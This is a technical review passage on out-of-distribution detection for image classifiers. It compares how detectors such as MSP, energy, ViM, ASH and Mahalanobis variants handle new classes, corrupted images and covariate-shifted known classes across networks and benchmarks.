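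Features can also respond to changes in appearance that don't change the classifier's answer. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, a ResNet-50 still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the zoom, that figure fell to 95.3% for MSP, 83.7% for energy and about 61% for both ViM and ReAct.

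This is only one photograph, which Yang and colleagues chose to make a point, but it is consistent with their larger comparison of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD, where the same three detectors were more sensitive to appearance than to class. Such detectors can respond to the many differences in framing and style in a far set from another collection, but ImageNet-OOD has very few of these differences.

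### What activation shaping removes

ReAct and ASH normally compute the energy score as their last step, so plain energy is the fair baseline for both. ASH reduces the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 10.5% to 4.3% on the ImageNet-1K far sets, but only from 24.1% to 21.8% on the near sets.

Similar classes share features, which probably explains much of the difference. A viola presumably produces much the same activations as a violin, at normal strength, so ReAct has little to clip. The strong activations that ASH keeps may be the ones the classifier uses to identify a violin. An unrelated image is more likely to get its score from unusually strong activations, which ReAct clips, or from many weak ones, which ASH removes.

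Whether they remove the right thing also depends on the network. SCALE, a successor to ASH, removes nothing and instead multiplies all the activations by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. Its theory assumes that familiar images have a higher ratio of mean activation to standard deviation than outliers do. When this holds, scaling improves detection and pruning makes it worse. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that this assumption failed in three of the four standard OpenOOD setups.

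Many newer networks also allow negative activations, so the sum of all the activations can be close to zero or even negative, and r loses its meaning. Guglielmo and Masana report these AUROCs for ImageNet, averaged over near and far sets:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| ASH-P (prunes only) | 85.4% | 16.9% | 22.3% |
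| ASH-S (prunes and scales) | 89.7% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 90.4% | 65.2% | 68.6% |

On the last two networks, both ASH variants are far below chance, meaning they usually rank outliers as more familiar than ID images. The scaling factor, which Guglielmo and Masana emphasise, can't be the whole explanation, because ASH-P fails just as badly without it and SCALE stays above chance with it. Pruning the smallest activations also deletes the negative ones, which may carry information in these networks.

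The paper's own method replaces each activation with the average training activation of the same rank, which preserves only the order. It scores 84.9% on ConvNeXt-B and 81.5% on ViT-B/16, but on the ResNet-50 it scores 86.6%, below SCALE and ASH-S. ASH's excellent results in the 2023 benchmark are therefore best understood as results for one family of networks.

### The same network trained 56 ways

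The ranking depends on how the network was trained, even when the architecture is fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. The eight outlier sets fall into four groups: near, far, "extreme" (grey digits and clothing) and synthetic images such as plain colours.

In an analysis of variance, the outlier group accounts for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The particular combination of network and detector accounts for another 21%, far more than either does alone. Without the near sets, the combination's share rises to 33%, because most detectors perform poorly on near outliers regardless of the network.

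ReAct, ASH and SCALE were at or close to their best on the original training recipe, which developers usually test on. Newer recipes change the activation patterns these methods rely on. GRAM, which compares statistics from several layers with those of the training images, averaged only 1.7 points below its score on the original recipe. Its average rank over the 56 networks was 6.5 out of 21, behind only SCALE at 5.2.

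That result is surprising, since GRAM scored below MSP in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K tests, with 61.7% on near sets and 79.7% on far ones. Its stability under newer recipes may explain some of the change. The choice of outliers probably matters too, because two of the four groups consist of digits, clothing and synthetic images, which simple image statistics can often identify. This ranking is therefore not a good reason to choose GRAM for detecting new classes that resemble familiar ones.

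### Does a more accurate classifier detect outliers better?

If accuracy predicted detection, testers could choose the most accurate classifier and worry less about detectors. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze et al., 2022) found that networks with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at recognising new ones, which is the best-known evidence for this idea. Later studies found a similar link across many pretrained networks, using MSP as the score.

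Part of the link between accuracy and new-class AUROC is arithmetic. By the mixture rule, new-class AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for correctly classified and misclassified ID images, weighted by the share of images in each group. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, MSP's AUROC is 90.7% for outliers against correctly classified images and 67.7% against misclassified ones. If both figures stayed fixed, 5 more points of accuracy would raise MSP's overall AUROC by about 1.2 points, without any improvement in how the network responds to outliers. The gain would be about 0.3 points for KNN (89.1% and 84.0%) and zero for GRAM (89.7% on both).

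Very low accuracy on the known classes can affect a detector differently on similar and unrelated outliers. Tajwar and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-100 network on a tenth of the data, which cut its accuracy from 79.3% to 37.4%. On CIFAR-10 outliers, MSP fell from 78.1% to 61.0% and the Mahalanobis detector from 75.3% to 55.3%. On house numbers, MSP fell from 80.7% to 55.8%, but the Mahalanobis detector only fell from 88.1% to 82.3%. A network that can barely tell the known classes apart is unlikely to separate them from a similar new one, but its features still distinguish house numbers from the known classes. The smaller training set may also have hurt detection in other ways, for example by making the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix harder to estimate.

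The link between accuracy and AUROC largely disappears above a moderate accuracy. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, their rank correlation is 0.38 for networks up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, and −0.08 for those at or above it. A correlation of −0.08 is negligible however small its p-value, so it is safer to say that AUROC rises with accuracy and then shows little trend than to say, as the paper does, that it rises and then falls. The rise itself is hard to attribute to accuracy alone, because most of the less accurate networks had adversarial training. This teaches a network to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input, but it also shrinks the differences between the network's logits.

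The fall is clearer for some detectors, particularly SCALE and ReAct. The paper links it to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These methods raise accuracy but narrow the range of the features and maximum logits, so the values for ID images and outliers overlap more.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two transformers that were about 5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 and found no noticeable advantage in detection. Pretraining mattered more. A simple classifier on top of DINOv2 features beat an ordinary supervised network of the same size on both near and far outliers. CLIP, used without any training on ImageNet, was much better than the supervised network on the far sets but had no clear advantage on the near ones.

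## Testing whether detectors flag corrupted images

The detectors rank differently again on corrupted images. The Mahalanobis detector did badly on both the near and far sets for ImageNet-1K, but a version that uses every layer of a vision transformer is the best detector of corrupted photographs in BROAD. This matters to testers who want to flag blurred photographs of known classes.

### Damage by software and damage by camera

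Hendrycks and Dietterich made the standard corruption set, ImageNet-C, in 2019 by using software to corrupt ImageNet's validation photographs. It has 15 types of corruption: several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted copies. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images. Each corrupted image has a clean original with the same content, so any difference between the detector's scores for the two comes from the corruption.

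Software adds this damage after a camera has recorded the picture. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) instead varied the lighting and the camera settings in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They showed 2,000 TinyImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off, using different shutter speeds, apertures and ISO settings, which control the sensor's sensitivity to light. They photographed half the pictures with 64 combinations of camera settings and the other half, reserved for testing, with 27. These photographs and some taken with automatic exposure make up ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 images.

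ImageNet-ES has no severity scale, but accuracy can be used instead. With the lamps on, a ResNet-50 classified 79.0% of the photographs correctly in the best group of settings and 4.5% in the worst. The object is not visible at all in some of the worst photographs. Baek and colleagues point out that a glowing screen doesn't reflect light or cast shadows as a real object would.

Training that helps a model with one of these kinds of damage can hurt it on the other. Training a ResNet-50 with two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. This experiment tested a classifier, not a detector, but it's a reason to be careful about using ImageNet-C to predict how a detector will handle a badly exposed photograph.

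### BROAD's twelve datasets

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built BROAD around ImageNet-1K as the ID set:

| Kind of shift | Datasets |
|---|---|
| New classes | iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O |
| Adversarial attacks | PGD, AutoAttack |
| Synthetic images | BigGAN, Stable Diffusion |
| Corruptions | Defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow, brightness |
| Several labels | CoComageNet |

They ran the detectors on a ResNet-50 and a ViT, without tuning them on outliers. The two attacks change pixels slightly to make a network err. Each attack has one version designed for the ResNet-50 and one for the ViT, and they tested both networks on both versions. The synthetic sets have 25 generated images per ImageNet class.

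CoComageNet has 2,000 photographs that each show at least two of 17 ImageNet classes. They come from another collection, COCO, so a detector might flag them because of their source. Guille-Escuret and colleagues checked this with COCO photographs that show only one of the classes. Detectors scored fairly close to chance on those, which suggests that their scores on CoComageNet are due to the extra object.

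The corruption part uses only four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types, all at severity 5. The table gives AUROC in percent, first for the ViT and then for the ResNet-50.

| | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Brightness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classifier accuracy* | 42.1 / 15.0 | 42.9 / 5.7 | 56.8 / 15.6 | 76.1 / 55.6 | |
| MSP | 88.8 / 94.1 | 85.7 / 94.9 | 77.1 / 87.6 | 62.8 / 70.3 | 78.62 / 86.71 |
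| Energy | 94.5 / 96.6 | 91.2 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 94.3 | 66.1 / 75.8 | 83.83 / 91.14 |
| ViM | 82.0 / 83.9 | 91.9 / 97.1 | 81.5 / 94.2 | 63.8 / 72.8 | 79.79 / 87.00 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 41.0 / 46.4 | 62.5 / 98.3 | 7.0 / 88.7 | 15.4 / 72.7 | 31.47 / 76.52 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 82.3 / 68.9 | 97.2 / 96.4 | 85.1 / 78.7 | 68.6 / 57.0 | 83.29 / 75.24 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.7 / 92.9 | 100.0 / 99.5 | 96.1 / 91.3 | 86.3 / 74.0 | 95.55 / 89.42 |

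### Choices that move the result

The choice of corruptions alone can change a detector's score by 20 points. On the ResNet-50, energy would score 97.2% if tested only on blur and noise, but 75.8% if tested only on brightness. The choice also affects which detector looks better. ViM beats MSP by 6.6 points on snow but loses to it by 10 points on blur.

Detection also depends on severity, since a weak enough corruption leaves the image almost unchanged and nearly impossible to flag. BROAD's figures therefore probably make the detectors look better than a test over all five levels would. The levels also aren't comparable across corruptions. At severity 5, the ResNet-50 still classifies 55.6% of the brightened images correctly but only 5.7% of the noisy ones.

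The last choice is whether to count every corrupted image as an outlier or only the misclassified ones, as in BROAD's second version of the test. On the ViT, the second version raises MSP's average from 78.6% to 95.8%. The change is largest for brightness, from 62.8% to 92.0%. The ViT classifies about three quarters of the brightened images correctly, and there is little reason to expect MSP to separate those from clean ones.

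A score of 95.8% therefore reflects error detection more than corruption detection. MSP also separates wrong from right answers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 89.2%. By contrast, the all-layer Mahalanobis detector is excellent at flagging corrupted images on the ViT, but its AUROC for errors on ordinary photographs is only 54.9%.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that detectors rank similarly in the two versions of the test, and suggest that there may be no need to trade one goal against the other. But the two versions use mostly the same outliers, because the ResNet-50 misclassifies about 84% to 94% of the blurred, snowy and noisy images at severity 5. The two versions could differ much more at mild severities, where the classifier gets most images right. When only misclassified images are counted, brightness goes from the last-layer Mahalanobis detector's hardest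 corruption on the ViT (68.6%) to its easiest (99.6%). This published result looks wrong, so the detector's average under that rule is hard to trust.

### Why the layer matters

The early layers of an image network respond mostly to edges, colours and fine texture. Training pushes the later layers to keep what helps identify the class and drop the rest. If a classifier still recognises a dog in a noisy image, its final features have to be roughly like those for a clean image of a dog, so much of the evidence of the noise may be gone by that point.

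Guille-Escuret and colleagues don't explain the gap between layers, but Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues provide some support for this account in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). They scored outliers separately at several layers of a ViT and found that ImageNet-C was easier to detect in earlier layers than in the last one. When they projected the features onto a plane, corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones at the last layer. At layers 4 and 7, the corrupted images were more separate from the clean ones and formed clusters by corruption type. The new classes in NINCO, by contrast, were easiest to detect at the last layer.

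This doesn't explain why the first block of BROAD's ViT scores 31.47%, far below chance. Its 7.0% on snow means that it almost always ranks a snowy image as more familiar than a clean one. Flipping the sign of the score would give 93.0%, so the first block contains plenty of information about snow, but the distance to the class mean ranks the images in the wrong order.

Suppose a layer has 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, so the squared distance from the mean averages 100. Noise that raises the standard deviation to 1.2 raises this average to 144, and a detector that flags images far from the mean gets an AUROC of over 95%. Blur or haze that lowers the standard deviation to 0.8 lowers the average to 64, and the AUROC falls below 2% because the damaged images are usually closer to the mean than clean ones.

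The ResNet-50's first block fits this fairly well, with 98.3% on noise and 46.4% on blur. But it also does well on snow, so the details depend on the network. One difference is that Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured only the ViT's class token, a summary vector that starts out the same for every image. After one block, there has been little chance for information about the picture to reach it.

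The first block alone scores 31.47% and the last layer alone 83.29%, while all layers together score 95.55%, so the layers in between probably contribute a lot. On the ResNet-50, however, the all-layer version does slightly worse than plain energy.

### Corruptions against new classes

The best version of the Mahalanobis detector depends on the type of outlier. For new classes, the version that uses the ViT's last layer has the highest AUROC of any detector in BROAD, and using all the layers instead lowers the AUROC by 8 points.

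| Detector | ViT, new classes | ViT, corruptions | ResNet-50, new classes | ResNet-50, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6% | 78.6% | 67.3% | 86.7% |
| Energy | 95.5% | 83.8% | 73.8% | 91.1% |
| ViM | 95.8% | 79.8% | 81.6% | 87.0% |
| DICE | 55.7% | 86.7% | 74.5% | 91.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4% | 83.3% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2% | 95.6% | 72.7% | 89.4% |

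DICE, which keeps only the most important weights of the last layer before computing the energy, is the most striking case. On the ViT, it is close to chance at detecting new classes but beats both MSP and energy at detecting corruptions. A tester who looked only at the corruption results would choose DICE over energy, even though it barely detects new classes.

Which family is harder seems to depend on the network. For most detectors, corruptions are harder than new classes on the ViT and easier on the ResNet-50. Part of this difference comes from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently. MSP scores 28.6% on ImageNet-O with BROAD's ResNet-50. Without that dataset, MSP averages 86.6% on new classes, almost the same as its score on corruptions.

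The ViT's lower corruption scores are easier to accept as they stand, because it classifies far more of the corrupted images correctly than the ResNet-50 does. This leaves fewer misclassified images for MSP to flag, as in Averly and Chao's tests on ImageNet-R.

ViM detects new classes better than MSP, but it has almost no advantage on corrupted images and does worse on images captured with real cameras. Baek and colleagues compared five detectors on ImageNet-ES using EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, and counted only misclassified images as outliers. MSP, ReAct and ODIN (which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image) consistently did better than ViM and ASH. On five sets of new classes, ViM did better than MSP, ODIN, ReAct and ASH.

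ViM did worst at the settings where accuracy was near zero, accepting many of the images. Very bad exposure can leave a picture almost black or almost white. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image when used with one modern network, so its failure here may be the same fault in a more realistic setting. The ImageNet-ES test scores detectors on catching the classifier's errors, which favours MSP. It therefore doesn't show that ViM is worse at noticing bad exposure when the classifier still gets the picture right.

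### Detectors on a network that has learned nothing

A detector can score highly at flagging corrupted images even when the network has learned nothing. Yang and colleagues saw this on the untrained networks they used to check ImageNet-OOD. They argue that a well-behaved detector should score about 50% on any outlier set when the network is untrained.

On ImageNet-C at its highest severity, the detectors instead flagged blurred images as outliers and rated noisy ones as more familiar than clean photographs. They also tended to rate ImageNet-R's drawings and other renditions as in-distribution. Random versions of two other convolutional networks gave similar results, except with ViM on one of them.

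Even with random weights, the size of a network's activations can depend on how much fine detail an image contains. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so a score that depends on activation size could easily move in opposite directions for the two. Yang and colleagues didn't trace the cause, but this explanation would fit.

Their argument is strongest for MSP and energy, which use only the network and so have no information about ImageNet when its weights are random. KNN and the Mahalanobis detector also use features of the training images, and even random features can preserve some of the difference between a sharp picture and a blurred one, so those two could reasonably flag blur. But rating noisy images as *more* familiar than clean ones is wrong for any detector that is supposed to flag corruption.

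A high AUROC on blurred images is weak evidence that the detector relies on what the network learned. With BROAD's ResNet-50, MSP scores 94.1% on blurred images, and some of that could come from the architecture's bias alone. The same bias would push the score on noisy images below 50%, so it can't explain the 94.9% MSP gets there. A tester can check for this bias by running the detector again with random weights and reporting that AUROC next to the trained one.

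If the signal moves in opposite directions for blur and noise, a good result on one corruption is weak evidence that the detector will flag an untested one. This matters even to an operator who only wants to detect a dirty lens and may not care where the signal comes from.

### The newest corruption results

Karmacharya and colleagues designed their detector, SAID, to use the information in the earlier layers. For each of several layers, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the layer's activations as a long list of features, only a fixed number of which can be active at once. SAID measures the cosine similarity between an image's list and the average list for the predicted class, then averages the similarities over the layers. It treats images with a low average similarity as unusual.

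SAID had a better average than seven other detectors across ImageNet-C, ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-R on both a ViT and a ResNet-50, though its margin was smaller on the ResNet-50. That average doesn't measure corruption alone, because ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions. SAID did better on every dataset when it used several layers instead of only the last one. KNN also improved with the extra layers, but the corrected Mahalanobis detector of Ren and colleagues sometimes got worse.

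Karmacharya and colleagues also tried giving some layers more weight. This helped with particular kinds of shift, but a tester would need to know in advance which kind to expect, so the team kept the plain average.

Results on CIFAR-10-C are much lower than BROAD's. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) tested ten detectors with a ResNet-18 and averaged the results over all the corruption types. Energy had the best AUROC, 62.6%, and MSP had 61.2%. The same two detectors averaged 85.2% and 80.3% on five sets of unrelated images. The dataset, the network and the list of corruptions all differ from BROAD's, and BROAD used only the highest severity, so the gap can't be attributed to any one difference. Quoting "about 90% on corruptions" as a general property of energy would therefore be misleading.

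Kozyra and Reinert's own detector, also called TASTE, is meant to respond only to changes that matter to the classifier. Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class and p the density of the training images. The score is built on

L f(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x),

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, supplies an estimate of ∇log p. Under mild conditions, L f averages zero over the training distribution. If the test images have density q instead, the average becomes −E_q[∇f · ∇log(q/p)], so a shift only registers if it points in a direction in which f changes.

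Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with points in a plane that follow a standard normal distribution and a network trained to predict x₂ − x₁. They move the points 10 units in different directions. For the exact function f = x₂ − x₁, moving them along (1, 1) leaves the prediction unchanged and the average at 0, while moving them along (1, −1) changes the prediction greatly and gives an average of 14.1. Both moves are the same length, so the two cases can't be told apart by the density of the training data. The trained network behaved the same way, as did a network trained on handwritten digits. Shifting a digit within the frame left that network's accuracy and TASTE score unchanged, while rotating it reduced the accuracy and raised the score.

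On CIFAR-10-C, TASTE got 61.9%, just behind energy and ASH. TASTE is supposed to ignore harmless damage, but a test that counts every corrupted image as an outlier penalises it for doing so. A test on misclassified images would measure it more fairly.

### Telling a blurred dog from a new animal

Even a detector that flags both corruptions and new classes usually doesn't indicate which one it has found. The distinction matters because a blurred image may call for cleaning the lens, and a new animal for collecting more photographs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single score helps little in telling types of outlier apart. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the detectors tested separated most outlier sets from clean images well, but the scores of the different outlier sets overlapped heavily. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers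 tried to identify an outlier's source from its score.

They also prove that this can happen with any single score. If different images can share a score, shifting probability between those images doesn't change how often each score occurs, so two different kinds of outlier can have exactly the same distribution of scores. The proof is correct, but it shows only that such outliers exist, without establishing that blur and new animals are an example. It also isn't specific to single scores, since the same construction works for a list of several scores as long as different images can share the whole list.

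The case for using several scores therefore rests on experiments. Jaziri and colleagues' method, DISC, follows an image through a diffusion model's denoising steps and records several statistics at different noise levels. In one example, they trained the model on butterflies. A structural similarity measure separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from normal ones, while a perceptual similarity measure responded more to CIFAR images than to the blacked-out ones. They report that DISC matches or beats existing detectors at ordinary OOD detection and can classify the type of shift.

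The results by layer suggest an approach that takes less work for a tester who already has a classifier. On a ViT, corruptions are easier to detect in earlier layers and NINCO's new classes in the last one, so reporting an early-layer score and a last-layer score separately might be enough to tell many corrupted images from new classes. Averaging the layers, as SAID and the all-layer Mahalanobis detector do, hides this difference between layers.

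## Testing whether detectors tolerate corrupted images of known classes

BROAD's corruption test rewards a detector for flagging a blurred image of a dog, even though dogs are a known class. A tester who only wants to find new classes needs the detector to accept that image. This kind of test therefore counts the image as in-distribution (ID), and the detector has to rank it as more familiar than an image of an unknown animal. Most detectors can barely do this, and several get the order wrong more often than right.

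### The full-spectrum protocol

A full-spectrum test leaves the outliers of a standard test alone and changes only the ID side. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues start from 45,000 clean images and add three sets of covariate-shifted ID (csID) images:

- **ImageNet-C**: 10,000 corrupted images, sampled evenly over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity.
- **ImageNet-R**: 30,000 cartoons, paintings and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
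- **ImageNet-V2**: 10,000 new photographs of the same 1,000 classes. They differ from the originals only in how the collectors sampled them.

The detector scores all 95,000 images as one ID group. The outliers, the network and the detector stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the added images.

Corrupted images make up only about a tenth of this group, and renditions make up almost a third. By the mixture rule, if a detector's AUROC on the corrupted images fell from 60% to zero, its overall AUROC would fall by only about 6 points. The ImageNet benchmark therefore mostly tests tolerance to artwork, so a tester who cares about blur and noise should score ImageNet-C separately.

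### How far the scores fall

The largest published drops in AUROC come from handwritten digits. In their 2022 full-spectrum paper, Yang and colleagues added 26,032 house-number digits and 9,298 postal digits to the MNIST test images. MSP's AUROC fell from 88.8% to 32.5% on the letters in notMNIST and from 98.7% to 52.2% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

The MNIST test images make up only 22% of the enlarged ID side. Applying the mixture rule in reverse gives an AUROC of about 17% for the letters against the added digits alone, so MSP gave a letter higher confidence than one of these digits about five times out of six. This is a severe failure, but the test is harsh because a network trained only on white digits on black probably misclassifies many coloured house numbers, and low confidence is justified on those. The paper doesn't report the network's accuracy on the added digits.

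Two other benchmarks in the same paper have no matching standard results, so they can't show whether full-spectrum testing lowers scores. On the chest X-ray benchmark, MSP gets 11.3% on CT scans when the ID data includes X-rays from other hospitals. MSP may have failed on the original hospital's X-rays too, so even a score this low doesn't establish the need for full-spectrum testing.

Yang and colleagues designed their style-cancelling score, SEM, for this setting. It computes log p(x) − log p(x_n), where x is the feature vector from the top of the network and x_n contains the first-layer style statistics. On the digits benchmark, SEM averages 88.5% on the near sets (letters and clothing), compared with 36.1% for MSP.

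The paper's own breakdown suggests that the subtraction does little of the work on those sets:

| Score | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| log p(x) alone | 87.3% | 60.8% |
| Style statistics alone | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| SEM | 88.5% | 69.7% |

The top features alone reach 87.3%. Removing style helps more on the far sets, but a score that uses only style does even better. The network is very small and the digits are simple, so the balance could differ for ordinary photographs.

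The drops on ImageNet-1K are smaller but still large. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that most detectors lose more than 10 points on the near sets. The table compares standard and full-spectrum AUROC for three of these detectors. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
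|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |

MSP goes from first to last on the near sets. The clean images still make up 47% of the in-distribution images and keep their old AUROC, so the drop on the added images must be about twice the drop shown in the table. When near outliers are compared with only the added images, this works out to an AUROC of about 47% for MSP, 53% for GradNorm and 50% for SHE, all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

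MOS, which trains the classifier with its classes sorted into broader groups, had the smallest drop on the near sets, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for full-spectrum work, but the training lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 72.8%.

Training the network with AugMix, a data augmentation method, gave the best near result, raising SHE's score from 61.2% to 69.7%. MSP's near score rose from 60.8% to 63.1%. SHE's far score, however, stayed at 83.1% with AugMix and fell to 76.7% with RandAugment, another augmentation method.

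### Shifted known classes against clean new ones

The full-spectrum AUROC mixes clean and shifted images, so the figures for shifted images above had to be worked out backwards. Yang and colleagues, the team behind ImageNet-OOD, measured them directly in 2023. They put only shifted images on the ID side and used their own clean photographs of new classes as outliers. The AUROCs are averages over 13 convolutional networks:

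| Detector | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

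An AUROC below 50% means the detector usually ranks an image of a known class as more unusual than an image of a new one. Every detector does this on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. KNN ranks a drawing of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown object almost three times out of four.

MSP and ViM are tied at 79.8% on clean images, so a standard test on these outliers gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose half of the ID images now come from ImageNet-C. The mixture rule gives

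MSP: (79.8 + 55.5) / 2 ≈ 67.7%

ViM: (79.8 + 46.4) / 2 = 63.1%.

The gap grows in proportion to the share of corrupted images. If a tenth of the images are corrupted instead of half, the figures are 77.4% and 76.5%, and the two detectors look almost equal again. The share should match what the system will encounter, because a tester who chooses it freely can produce nearly any gap between 0 and 9 points.

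Yang and colleagues also measured how many useful images a deployed system would lose, which AUROC doesn't show. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted the correctly classified images that it also flagged. MSP flagged 18% of those in clean ImageNet, 42% in ImageNet-R and 54% in ImageNet-C. ViM was only slightly worse on clean images, at 22%, but flagged 69% in ImageNet-R and 85% in ImageNet-C. An operator who chose ViM based on its results on clean images would lose most of the corrupted images that the classifier had classified correctly.

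### Equal distance, unequal response

One could defend the detectors by arguing that a cartoon of a dog is further from ordinary photographs than a clean photograph of a new object is. If so, ranking the cartoon as more unusual would be a reasonable response to distance and not a special sensitivity to style.

Yang and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD at equal distances argues against this defence. They cut each dataset into 100 subsets by distance from ImageNet-1K and computed a detector's AUROC for every subset against ordinary ImageNet images. For each dataset they then fitted a line

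AUROC = β · distance + α.

Here a high AUROC means that the detector flags the subset easily, which is desirable for ImageNet-OOD but not for ImageNet-R. Both lines slope upwards, so AUROC does rise with distance. But for energy, the 95% confidence interval for α is 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. Something in the renditions besides this distance therefore affects energy's scores, and the same is true of ViM and ReAct.

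The results depend on the network that measures distance, which was trained on photographs and may place a drawing closer to a photo than the classifier does. They also depend on α, which describes a subset at distance zero and so requires extending the line beyond the data. The gap at realistic distances depends on both slopes. But the plotted subsets do show the gap at similar distances, so the conclusion doesn't rest entirely on the extrapolation.

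To accept the zoomed ostrich photograph, an operator using ViM would need a threshold that also accepts 38.4% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. With MSP, the figure is less than 5%.

### When the outliers are corrupted too

Full-spectrum tests compare a blurred dog with a sharp picture of an unknown animal, but real fog would obscure both. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore applied the same corruption to ID images and outliers. They tested a RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional model, with all 15 corruption types at severity 5. ImageNet was the ID set, and the outlier sets were ImageNet-O, Places, SUN (another collection of scenes), iNaturalist and Textures.

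| Detector | Needs training data | Both sides clean | Both sides corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 86.94% | 72.81% |
| Energy | No | 85.52% | 76.15% |
| ODIN | No | 81.86% | 80.01% |
| GradNorm | No | 57.26% | 77.44% |
| KNN | Yes | 75.87% | 37.77% |
| ViM | Yes | 87.60% | 30.28% |
| Corrected Mahalanobis | Yes | 91.03% | 50.69% |
| DART | No | 96.13% | 89.05% |

The corrected Mahalanobis detector is the best of the older methods on clean images but falls to chance on corrupted ones. Lee and colleagues attribute such losses to training statistics that no longer match the test images. This mismatch explains a fall towards 50% fairly well, but it doesn't explain ViM's 30%. At that score, ViM still separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, ViM fell only from 75.6% to 62.9%, so the reversal isn't a general property of the method.

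Recent detectors based on CLIP have smaller drops in their scores, but the scores still drop a lot. The score of LoCoOp, which learns its text prompts from a few example images, fell from 97.1% to 84.2%.

DART, Lee and colleagues' own detector, starts from the idea that a shared corruption moves both groups in feature space but leaves them apart. It tries to follow them as they move, using only the stream of unlabelled test images:

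1. It splits the first batch into two groups by MSP, placing the cut where it best separates high scores from low ones.
2. It averages the features of each group. These averages are the ID prototype and the outlier prototype.
3. It scores each later image by d_I / (d_I + d_O), where d_I and d_O are the distances to the two prototypes. An image at distance 2 from the ID prototype and 6 from the other one scores 2/8 = 0.25, which is fairly familiar. (The paper subtracts this from 1, so that high means familiar.)
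4. It splits each new batch by this score, drops the images furthest from their prototype, and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.
5. It repeats this at several layers of the network and averages the scores.

Every tenth batch, DART also checks whether the prototypes have swapped places, by comparing them with images that currently have high MSP.

The results are impressive if a batch contains a good mixture of ID images and outliers. The main tests used 100 of each per batch, which is far more outliers than most systems will see. In a separate test with a ResNet-50 and iNaturalist, AUROC fell from 96.5% with equal numbers to 70.3% when nine images in ten were ID. Lee and colleagues raised this to 96.2% by starting with five balanced batches and updating more slowly. But an operator can't easily arrange a balanced start without already having outliers.

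DART also relies on the outliers resembling each other. It stayed above 90% when Lee and colleagues mixed two outlier sets, but fell to 68.1% when they mixed all five. They consider such a mixture unrealistic, since a car's camera may record an unfamiliar type of vehicle but won't record medical scans. That assumption is reasonable for one camera in one place, but much less so for a service that accepts uploads from anyone.

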